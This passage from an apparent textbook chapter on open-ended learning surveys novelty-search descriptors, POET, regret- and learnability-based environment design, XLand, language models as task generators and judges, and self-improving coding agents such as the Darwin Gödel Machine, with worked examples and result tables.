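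Dominated novelty search did badly in these tests, with a negative QD-score on both portrait tasks. But SQUAD had the advantage of using information about how each small change to a solution would alter its descriptor. Physics simulators and real robots usually do not provide this information, so the results do not show that SQUAD would also perform better there.

### Who decides what counts as different

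Novelty search has no stated goal, but the choice of descriptor affects where it searches. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley changed only the descriptor. When they recorded only which square of a 4 × 4 grid the robot ended in, the search took about three times as long but still usually succeeded. When they recorded the robot's distance from the goal, it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. All places at the same distance counted as one behaviour, so a robot that had got past an obstacle could look the same as one stuck in a dead end.

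The original descriptor, the final position, suited the task because the goal was also a position. A search that keeps reaching new places in an enclosed maze will eventually reach the goal. Pugh and colleagues call such a descriptor *aligned* with quality. Choosing it gives the search some help, though much less than a score that indicates where the goal is. In this maze, however, the more informative score hindered the search far more than it helped.

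People often want variety that is not aligned with quality. For example, searching for creatures with different numbers of legs does not lead towards better walking. Pugh and colleagues found that a poorly aligned descriptor can prevent the search from finding the best solutions on very deceptive problems. They address this by using several descriptors at once, so that one can drive the search while another records the variety the user wants.

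The choice of descriptors also determines what an archive discards. A grid based on foot contact keeps only the fastest gait for each contact pattern, so it discards a quiet gait if a noisy one with the same pattern is faster, even though the designer never stated a preference for noise. The exact choice sometimes matters less. Cully and colleagues got similar results with the damaged robot when they picked six descriptors at random from a list of 63, although they had chosen the list themselves.

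Several groups have tried to learn the descriptor, often by training an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a record of behaviour into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. Those numbers become the descriptor, so nobody has to choose which features matter. However, the network keeps whatever helps most with reconstruction. If a robot's camera sees a flickering lamp, one of the numbers may encode the lamp's brightness, and the archive will then collect policies that differ only in how the lamp looked. METRA's temporal distance avoids this error by ignoring changes that take no time to make, but it favours behaviours that travel far. Even the search inside a pretrained model used descriptors that people chose.

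A better descriptor cannot produce behaviours that the environment does not allow. Replacing the 3 × 3 grid of gaits with a 300 × 300 one would let the archive hold 90,000 gaits instead of 9, but most neighbouring gaits would look identical. Lehman and Stanley make the same point about their maze, where a search could go on forever finding robots that stop in slightly different places. A person watching would soon lose interest, even though each robot would be new by the chosen measure.

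## Generating tasks and environments as the agent learns

A search in a fixed maze eventually runs out of interesting behaviours to find, but moving a wall can create more. Some familiar routes stop working, and a previously useless controller may become the best one. A *task generator* is the part of a system that makes such changes while the agent learns.

New tasks are easy to make, but an agent can learn little from most of them. In maze solving, for example, the useful mazes are those the agent solves some of the time, rather than never or always, and these change as the agent improves. A generator therefore needs a rule for choosing tasks as well as a way of making them.

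### How POET works

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A short list of numbers describes each course's stump height, gap width, step size, number of steps and ground roughness. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network. The walker earns points for moving forwards and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

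POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, and then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate.** Pick courses whose agents score at least 200, and change some of their numbers slightly to make new courses.
2. **Filter.** Test the parent course's agent on each new course. Discard the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and give priority to the courses least like earlier ones.
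3. **Optimise.** Train every agent a little further on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** Regularly test each agent on the other courses, both as it is and after one training step. If it beats the agent already there, a copy takes over that course.

Suppose an agent scores 270 on a course with low stumps, and POET makes three variants of the course. The agent scores 310 on the first, 140 on the second and 15 on the third. POET adds only the second to its population of courses, because the first is too easy and the third too hard. A copy of the agent then starts training on the new course. When the population exceeds its limit of 20 courses, POET retires the oldest one.

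### Solutions found by a detour

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and made five attempts at each by training new agents directly on it with the same optimisation algorithm. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, far below the 230 needed to count as solved. The agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which avoids the penalty for falling.

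A stronger comparison used a series of courses that began with flat ground and moved step by step towards the target. This often worked for the easiest group of POET's courses but not for the two harder groups. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

One transfer shows how practising on obstacles can help an agent on a course that has none. On the original flat course, the agent had learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET then created a version with small stumps and placed a copy of this agent there, which kept tripping until it learned to stand up. At iteration 1,175, the upright agent moved back to the flat course and replaced the kneeling one. With further training it reached 349 points, while the kneeling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

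These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The researchers chose the target courses from those POET had already solved, so POET could not fail. The budget for the graded series also covered only the training along the successful line of ancestors, not the rest of the population that POET had to train to find that line. The results are good evidence that an indirect route can succeed where a direct one fails, but they do not show that POET would reach a target chosen in advance.

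### Novelty without a list of features

The original POET judged how new a course was by comparing its stumps, gaps and roughness with those of earlier courses. This works only for features the designer has listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compared how agents ranked on each course. It tested every current and past agent, clipped their scores to a fixed range, and converted the results to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

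Suppose three agents rank −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on flat ground. If a slope lowers all their scores but leaves the order unchanged, the sloped course is at distance 0 from the flat one. If high stumps reverse the order, the distance is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$. This could happen if one agent walks with a leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. The new measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-made one to produce equally varied and difficult courses, but it can be used with any kind of environment.

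Enhanced POET also allowed a richer description of the terrain. A small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, and mutations can make this network more complex without limit. After about 20,000 iterations, the original POET stopped producing new courses that its agents could eventually solve. Enhanced POET kept producing them until the experiment ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

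### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit one walker and one scoring rule. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a rule that would work in any environment. In *unsupervised environment design*, the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm sets them during training. Each complete set of parameter values is called a *level*.

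Choosing levels at random rarely produces anything with the structure of a maze. Choosing those on which the agent scores worst produces impossible levels, such as a goal behind a solid wall. Dennis and colleagues instead choose levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} V_\theta(\pi^*) - V_\theta(\pi).$$

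$\theta$ now stands for the level's parameters, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on that level. An impossible level has zero regret because no policy does better than the agent's.

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so the PAIRED method estimates it with a second agent. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developer wants to train, the *antagonist* is the second agent, and the *teacher* is a network that builds the levels. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.

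| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal in plain view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal behind a corner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Goal at the end of a long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the agents get more reward for faster solutions, as in this example, the teacher gets the largest reward for the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist has learned to look behind corners, the teacher gets no reward for that level and has to build a harder one.

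Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if the three players reach an equilibrium in which the teacher and antagonist jointly play a best response. If some policy can solve every solvable level, and success is clearly worth more than failure, the protagonist also solves them all. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

In tests on mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained on worst-case levels solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

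### Replaying and editing levels

A teacher network is hard to train because it places dozens of walls before it gets any reward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing game, agents trained with PAIRED did worse than agents trained on random levels. The teacher exploited accidental differences between the two drivers, and its tracks gradually became simpler.

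*Prioritised level replay* generates levels at random instead of learning to build them. It tests the agent on each level and stores those with the highest estimated regret, and the agent then practises on the stored levels. In the robust version, the agent learns only from stored levels, and the random levels only supply candidates. Training on less data improved the results. In the maze tests, the method did significantly better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after three billion.

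There is no antagonist, so the method estimates regret from the agent's own predictions. The agent's value network predicts the return $V(o_t)$ still to come after each observation $o_t$. One estimate, *maximum Monte Carlo*, compares these predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big).$$

If the agent once scored 0.8 and now predicts 0.3 throughout, the estimate is 0.5. The other estimate, *positive value loss*, averages the occasions on which events turn out better than predicted:

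$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max\Big(\sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\Big), \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(o_{k+1}) - V(o_k).$$

The surprise at step $k$ is $\delta_k$, and $\lambda$ controls how much later surprises count.

Random generation becomes inefficient when interesting levels are rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which instead makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding or removing a few blocks, and keeps the results that also have high estimated regret. It relies on similar levels having similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built complicated mazes. In a much larger maze than any used in training, its agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for prioritised replay.

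Parker-Holder and colleagues also used ACCEL on POET's obstacle courses. It produced courses as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% as many training steps as POET, but it trained a single generalist instead of a specialist for each course. On varied courses from the hardest group, this agent succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for prioritised replay. But it rarely succeeded on the courses that POET's specialists had solved.

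Learned teachers are still viable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports changes to PAIRED that made it perform comparably to replay methods, including bonuses for more random choices by the teacher and both agents.

### What regret estimates measure

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the estimates do what their names suggest. They collected 2,500 levels for a simulated wheeled robot that navigates with a laser range finder, spread evenly from levels it never solved to levels it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not pick out the levels that the robot solved only sometimes, and its estimates rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it often prioritized levels the robot had already mastered.

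Poor value predictions are a suspected cause of errors in maximum Monte Carlo's regret estimates. If a robot that sees only part of a level always scores 0.9 but predicts 0.6, maximum Monte Carlo estimates regret at 0.3, when the true regret may be zero. It can also underestimate regret. On a solvable level that the robot has never solved, $R_{\max}$ is zero, so the estimate is zero or lower even though the true regret is as high as it can be.

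Their replacement is a score for *learnability*, which earlier work on curricula had also used. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the score is

$$p(1-p).$$

The first factor is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and the second is how much it can still improve. The next table compares this score with two others, assuming that a solved level earns 1 and a failed level earns 0.

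| Level | Success rate $p$ | Failure rate $1-p$ | True regret | Learnability $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability is also the variance of the result, so it is zero when every attempt ends the same way. GRPO likewise learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, because those rewards have no variance.

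The resulting algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, typically tries 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, each batch is half stored levels and half new random ones. Rutherford and colleagues compared it with prioritised replay, random levels and, in most of the tests, ACCEL. To measure robustness, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and looked at how each method performed on the levels where it did worst.

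With a single robot, all methods had similar average success rates, but choosing levels by learnability did better on the worst levels. It also did best on the worst levels of a standard maze environment, although most methods performed about equally on mazes designed by hand. With several robots, it outperformed the regret-based methods, which had failed to beat random levels. It also beat prioritised replay and random levels on a set of small grid games with changing rules.

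Rutherford and colleagues also selected only solvable levels and ranked them by failure rate, which is close to true regret. The robot did as well as it did when levels were chosen by learnability, so the regret principle worked when regret was measured accurately. However, this method requires knowing in advance which levels are solvable, and that information is usually unavailable in practice.

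Choosing environments by regret can fail even when regret is computed exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) considers T-shaped mazes in which the agent cannot know which arm holds the reward. Their regret is always 1, because a policy made for that particular maze would go the right way. Ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, so the teacher keeps choosing T-mazes even though the agent can improve only on the ordinary ones.

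Learnability has a similar weakness. If a door opens at random in half of all attempts, $p$ stays at 0.5 and the level keeps the maximum score, like the static on the noisy television. Rutherford and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic environments with a yes-or-no result. The score can also overlook levels that the agent is just starting to solve. If the true success rate is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail and the estimated learnability will be zero.

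Later work has pursued both approaches. *TRACED* (2025) tries to improve the regret estimate by including how badly the agent predicts what its environment will do next. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which generates levels as program code, uses $p(1-p)$.

### XLand and the adaptive agent

The largest experiments with generated tasks used XLand, a simulated 3D world built at DeepMind. In 2021 the company's Open-Ended Learning Team described it in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. An XLand task combines a landscape, a set of players and a goal for each player. The goals consist of simple relations, such as holding a yellow sphere or being near a purple cube, joined by "and" and "or". Players' goals can agree, conflict or be unrelated, so the same generator produces cooperative, competitive and solitary games.

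To select a task, the system had the agent and a simple control policy play several episodes each. It kept the task only if

1. the agent seldom achieved a high score, so there was something left to learn;
2. the agent usually did better than the control policy, so its actions made a difference;
3. the control policy did badly, so the task was not trivial.

The thresholds that defined "seldom" and "usually" also changed during training. The system trained several agents with different thresholds and copied the settings of the more capable ones. Training ran through five generations, and each new agent learned at first from its predecessor. Each agent in the last generation had 200 billion steps of experience, from 3.4 million tasks in about 4,000 landscapes.

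The tests used generated tasks kept out of training, and games written by people, including hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. This breadth is impressive, but earning some reward is a much lower standard than playing well. On unfamiliar tasks, the agent often moved objects around until the goal happened to be satisfied and then stopped. After a little further training on each, it did well on some new tasks that were hard to learn from scratch.

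The second version of XLand added rules for how objects change. For example, a sphere that touches a cube might vanish and leave a pyramid, and the agent may have to discover this by experiment. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team used it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, published in 2023. Their agent, AdA, attempts the same task several times. Its network weights stay fixed during the test, but it keeps its memory when the world resets after each attempt, so it can use one attempt to find out the rules and the next to apply them.

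Two ways of choosing AdA's training tasks each produced better agents than choosing at random. One was a filter like XLand's, which compared the agent's results with those of a player that did nothing. The other was prioritised level replay. Larger networks, longer memories and larger pools of training tasks also helped.

The tests included 30 hand-designed tasks, which people also played. AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as the human players, within minutes, though people solved some difficult tasks that it could not. This is the strongest evidence that a wide enough range of generated tasks can teach an agent to explore and adapt rather than just repeat solutions. But Hughes and colleagues, who use AdA as an example in their argument for open-endedness, expect its novelty to level off with longer training because XLand's variety and the number of skills the network can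 hold are both limited.

### Opponents as a source of tasks

Competition can supply new tasks without anyone designing a task generator. In *self-play*, an agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated room, and each team's solution created a new problem for the other. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could use them.

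However, an opponent that beats the current player may just repeat an earlier one. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always trains against its latest version. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, and then rock again. The player keeps repeating this cycle but appears to improve steadily, because each version beats the one before it. If it trains against all its past versions instead, it loses to the old paper versions when it returns to rock. The mixture of moves over the whole history then settles towards one-third each, which no opponent can exploit.

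Large systems keep old opponents so that the agent doesn't forget how to beat them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player for the strategy game StarCraft II, chose among past opponents according to how often it beat them. Keeping old opponents doesn't create variety, however, if they all have similar weaknesses.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which chooses the opponent and the level together. It keeps a population of past opponents, each with its own store of high-regret levels. The following regrets show why choosing the opponent and level separately can fail.

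| | Arena 1 | Arena 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Opponent B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | |

Opponent B and arena 1 have the highest average regret, but together they give a regret of only 0.4. The agent has most to learn from opponent A in arena 1. During MAESTRO's training, the laser-tag arenas gained more walls, and the racing tracks gained more sharp turns, although the objective did not explicitly reward complexity.

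Self-play keeps the rules of the game fixed. Wang and colleagues argue in the original POET paper that agents will not learn to write poetry or invent mathematics no matter how long they compete at Go or at pushing each other off a pedestal. They conclude that the environment must also change, and eventually the reward function.

### Physics puzzles, recorded matches and generated worlds

Kinetix, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, widens the range of tasks by generating the machines as well as the terrain. Each task is a two-dimensional scene of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on how the parts are connected, this can mean walking, driving, grasping or playing something like pinball. One policy trained on tens of millions of random scenes, selected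 for learnability.

The policy solved some human-designed scenes it had never seen. With further training on a particular scene, it did much better than a policy trained from scratch, and it solved some scenes that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The random scenes thus served as stepping stones to the test scenes, though nobody had designed them for that purpose.

A selection rule can also use more than a score. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), a model that understands video recommended the next battle for a team of StarCraft units, based on a recording of the team's play, its win rate and a list of earlier tasks. In one recording, the team gained a clear advantage but then lost to a single enemy. The win rate was 0%, so the battle's learnability score would have been zero,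 but the model recommended continuing with the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

The researchers then trained each team further on three battles that were not in any curriculum. The table shows the final win rates, averaged over five runs.

| How the training battles were chosen | 10 marines v. 11 | 3 stalkers v. 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
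| No earlier battles | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Prioritised replay, positive value loss | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Same model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

Video made almost no difference in the first battle but a large difference in the other two. The comparison with prioritised replay is less informative, because its curricula contained little variety and the resulting teams did worse than teams with no earlier training. The method may suit these battles poorly, which wouldn't show a problem with numerical scores in general. Pantè and colleagues also found that training directly on each test battle with carefully tuned settings beat their method in two of the three, though finding those settings took about 100 times as many steps as a whole curriculum.

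Another approach replaces the simulator with a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, from 2025, describes an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, practising inside the model and never in the game itself. Practising this way takes fewer resources, but the researchers still chose the tasks. Google DeepMind went further that year, reporting that its agent SIMA 2 had improved by practising in worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a text description. Such worlds need no hand-built simulator, but an agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

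### The boundaries of the task space

Each of these generators works within a space that its designers defined. POET's stumps and gaps have a maximum size, so its courses eventually reach a maximum difficulty. Enhanced POET can generate terrain of any shape, but the walker's body stays the same. Wang and colleagues accept that the system will run out of new courses the walker can cross, which they attribute to the obstacle courses rather than the algorithm.

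The number of possible tasks is a poor measure of how far away this boundary is. Doubling the number of colours in XLand would multiply the number of goals without requiring a new skill, whereas adding a single rule that lets objects combine can make experimentation necessary. The StarCraft curricula chose from only 12 training maps, so even a model that analyses every match can't select a battle outside that set.

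A better selection rule cannot correct a poor choice of parameters. Jiang and colleagues warn against expecting agents to cope with conditions that the free parameters do not represent. A warehouse robot trained on every possible arrangement of shelves may fail on a wet floor if the simulator has no setting for friction. Program code can describe far more environments than a list of numbers can, but the simulator that runs the code still limits what can happen in them.

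## Language models as generators of variation and judges of interest

A task can be new and learnable and still not be worth practising. An agent that can kick a ball into a goal can next learn to kick it into a goal ten centimetres to the left, and then twenty. A generator that selects only for novelty and learnability does not favour more worthwhile tasks over these small variations.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that no formula for interest has solved this problem, because a search that maximises a formula finds trivial ways to score highly on it. They instead use a language model as the judge, relying on what it has learned from human writing about what people find interesting.

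### Filtering tasks twice

OMNI first measures how quickly the agent's success rate on each task is changing. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the success rate, adjusts both to give more weight to changes at low success rates, and takes the difference:

$$\text{learning progress} = |p_{\text{recent}} - p_{\text{gradual}}|.$$

Because of the absolute value, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is starting to forget. OMNI then prompts a language model with a list of the tasks the agent does well to predict which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each task the model labels boring by 0.001.

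Suppose an agent can already collect one piece of wood. Its learning progress is 0.3 on collecting two pieces, 0.3 on collecting three and 0.1 on building a table. If the agent divides its practice in proportion to learning progress alone, the table gets 14% of it. If the language model labels the two wood tasks boring, their weights fall from 0.3 to 0.0003 each and the table gets more than 99%.

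The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting more of the same material, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

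| How the tasks were chosen | Crafter, interesting tasks | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 82 | 8 |

In Crafter, the agent trained with the language model also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. This is probably because advanced tasks require the agent to collect the same material several times.

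Replacing the language model with a perfect judge made almost no difference. The correct answers were known in this test because the boring tasks were repeats, combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. The result therefore shows that a language model can recognise redundancy, but not that it can tell which of two quite different tasks will lead to more discoveries.

In a third test, GPT-4 invented the tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when it trained on randomly assembled tasks selected by learning progress. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so much of this gain probably came from GPT-4 proposing feasible tasks rather than interesting ones.

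### Writing the environment as code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the method so that the language model also writes the environment and the reward. Each round has six steps:

1. Pick a task at random from an archive and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including ones the agent failed to learn.
2. Ask a language model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
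3. Have a language model write the task as a Python program, which sets up the scene, moves the objects, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt ends. If the program doesn't run, return the error message to the model, up to five times.
4. Ask a language model whether the new task is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discard it if not.
5. Train an agent on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
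6. Use a separate piece of generated code to check for success. If the agent failed, revise the task and try again, and after several failures store it as a failed task.

The second check of interest is useful because the model that proposes a task is shown only a small part of the archive. The separate success check is useful because the reward often includes partial credit to help the agent learn. For a running task, the reward might depend on speed, while the success check tests only whether the robot has passed a certain point.

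Faldor and colleagues tested this with a simulated wheeled robot that had six actions. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six. After it had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined the two into a harder bridge, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot could not push a box onto a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks.

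The generated code that checked whether the robot had succeeded was a weak point. In a study with 50 people, its results matched their judgements only 72.7% of the time. When the code wrongly marks a task as a success, the task enters the archive as a stepping stone even though the robot has not mastered it.

Faldor and colleagues tested the archive and the judgement of interest with ablations, removing one at a time. Removing either made the tasks less varied and reduced the number of new, interesting tasks that the system created and solved. The second measure relied on a language model to decide what was interesting, so it favoured the version that selected tasks in the same way. The evidence for variety doesn't have this problem, but it comes from only three runs per method. They report a p-value below 0.05, which an exact rank test cannot produce with so few runs, even if every run of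 one method beats every run of the other.

### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder gives a harder test of machine taste because it has no list of right answers. The 2026 replication, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the website's visitors with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each picture comes from a small neural network that converts a position on the canvas into a colour, and mutations to the network change the picture. A session works as follows:

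1. The model sees 100 published pictures, including highly rated, recent and random ones. It picks one to develop or starts afresh.
2. It sees 15 variants and chooses one or more as parents of the next 15.
3. After 20 generations, it publishes one picture with a title.

Other copies of the model rated the published pictures, and these ratings affected what later sessions showed. The models were given no goal, only a brief description of the website. They published very quickly when they could choose the timing, so the researchers fixed the session length at slightly below the human average.

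Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the standard model. Recognisability measures how well the pictures match the names of 1,824 common objects. Visual variety measures how much the pictures differ according to an image model, and variety of meaning measures how much Gemini's captions for them differ.

| Setting | Recognisability | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
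|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: no noise, memory of one step, one personality | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| 25% of choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| 75% of choices random | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
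| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With the standard settings, the archive was more recognisable than one built by random choices but hardly more varied. It contained dozens of slight variations on the same pictures, and shapes like foxes and fishbones recurred often. Making a quarter of the choices random increased variety without reducing recognisability, but making more of them random left the pictures less sharp. Even with some random choices, the model kept choosing the same few pictures to develop, so much of the archive remained closely related.

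A longer memory did not reliably make the pictures more varied. Without memory, the model often published duplicates, and a memory of one step largely prevented this. With a memory of ten steps, several runs produced many nearly identical pictures of soda cans seen from above. The pictures became varied again when the model could see the whole session, but the researchers had also told it to explain how each picture was new, so the longer memory may not be the only cause.

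To imitate a crowd, the researchers had another language model write up to 1,000 personality descriptions and gave one to the model at the start of each session. With ten personalities, the model tended to stay in a different part of the archive for each. When given a personality that liked terracotta, it published many almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000, variety of meaning slightly exceeded the human level, but 10–20% of the pictures were fine, noisy patterns that people could not interpret and that hardly appeared in the other experiments. The researchers compare these patterns to adversarial images, which are designed to fool a neural network.

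### What a machine judge can be trusted with

The language models that judged tasks in OMNI had an easier job than the models in Picbreeder. They compared a proposed task with tasks the agent had already mastered, with instructions to look for something different. The Picbreeder models had to follow their own preferences, which hardly changed from one session to the next, whereas the original Picbreeder website had thousands of visitors with different tastes. This suggests that a language model is more reliable for detecting repetition than for choosing a direction for the search.

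A more advanced model may not solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was more prone to keep refining particular pictures, and two smaller open models produced only noise. These results come from one type of picture and a few models, so they don't establish a general limit.

The experiment with 1,000 personalities also shows why a machine should not be the only judge of its own output. That archive scored close to the human one, but anyone looking at it would have noticed the noise. Zhang and colleagues expected a similar problem with OMNI if a task generator were trained to satisfy the judge. They warned that the judge would eventually stop being a good guide to what is interesting, and suggested updating the judge with human ratings.

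### Searching through programs

When a program can be tested automatically, a language model can supply the variation and leave the judging to the test. A random change to a program's text usually breaks it, but a language model can make a substantial change that still runs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 as a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery, is a well-known example of this approach. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, use a similar loop to design optimisation algorithms:

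1. Sample a parent from the stored programs, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. Give a language model the parent's code, scores, error logs and earlier changes, and have it edit the code.
3. Run the new program on a set of test problems and score it.
4. Store the new program and its results as a child of its parent.

Their score measures how much of the possible improvement a program achieves:

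$$\text{score} = \frac{f^0 - f^T}{f^0 - f^*},$$

where $f^0$ is the cost of the first solution, $f^T$ the cost of the best solution found and $f^*$ the lowest possible cost. If a program reduces the cost of a delivery route from 80 to 35 and the best possible cost is 20, it scores 45/60, or 0.75. This scale lets the system average results from problems with very different costs. A program that crashes gets no score and cannot become a parent.

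Starting from a simple template, this search produced algorithms that outperformed human-designed ones on three types of optimisation problem. Its archive preserves different approaches, as in MAP-Elites, but has no grid of behaviours and does not reward programs for being different. Variety comes from the model's edits and from giving weaker programs a chance to reproduce.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

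The program being improved can also make the edits itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on a coding benchmark instead.

Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code that controls how it works. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and a language model analyses records of the parent's benchmark attempts to suggest an improvement. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new agent on the benchmark. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores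 worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children has a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 20% and has one child has a weight of 0.10. The weaker agent is twice as likely to become the next parent because the search has explored fewer changes to it.

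Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, and from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents learned to edit selected lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the first scored 14.2%. The first agent scored about the same on the 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, so part of the larger gain on the 50 tasks was specific to those tasks or came from picking the luckiest of many agents.

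The improvements also carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19% for the first agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved the same model's Polyglot score only slightly, from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### Continuing from the best agent, the latest or any

The ablations test exploration against exploitation directly, because they change which agent the search continues from.

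| Source of the next agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, by score and number of children | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Any agent, with the first agent making every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

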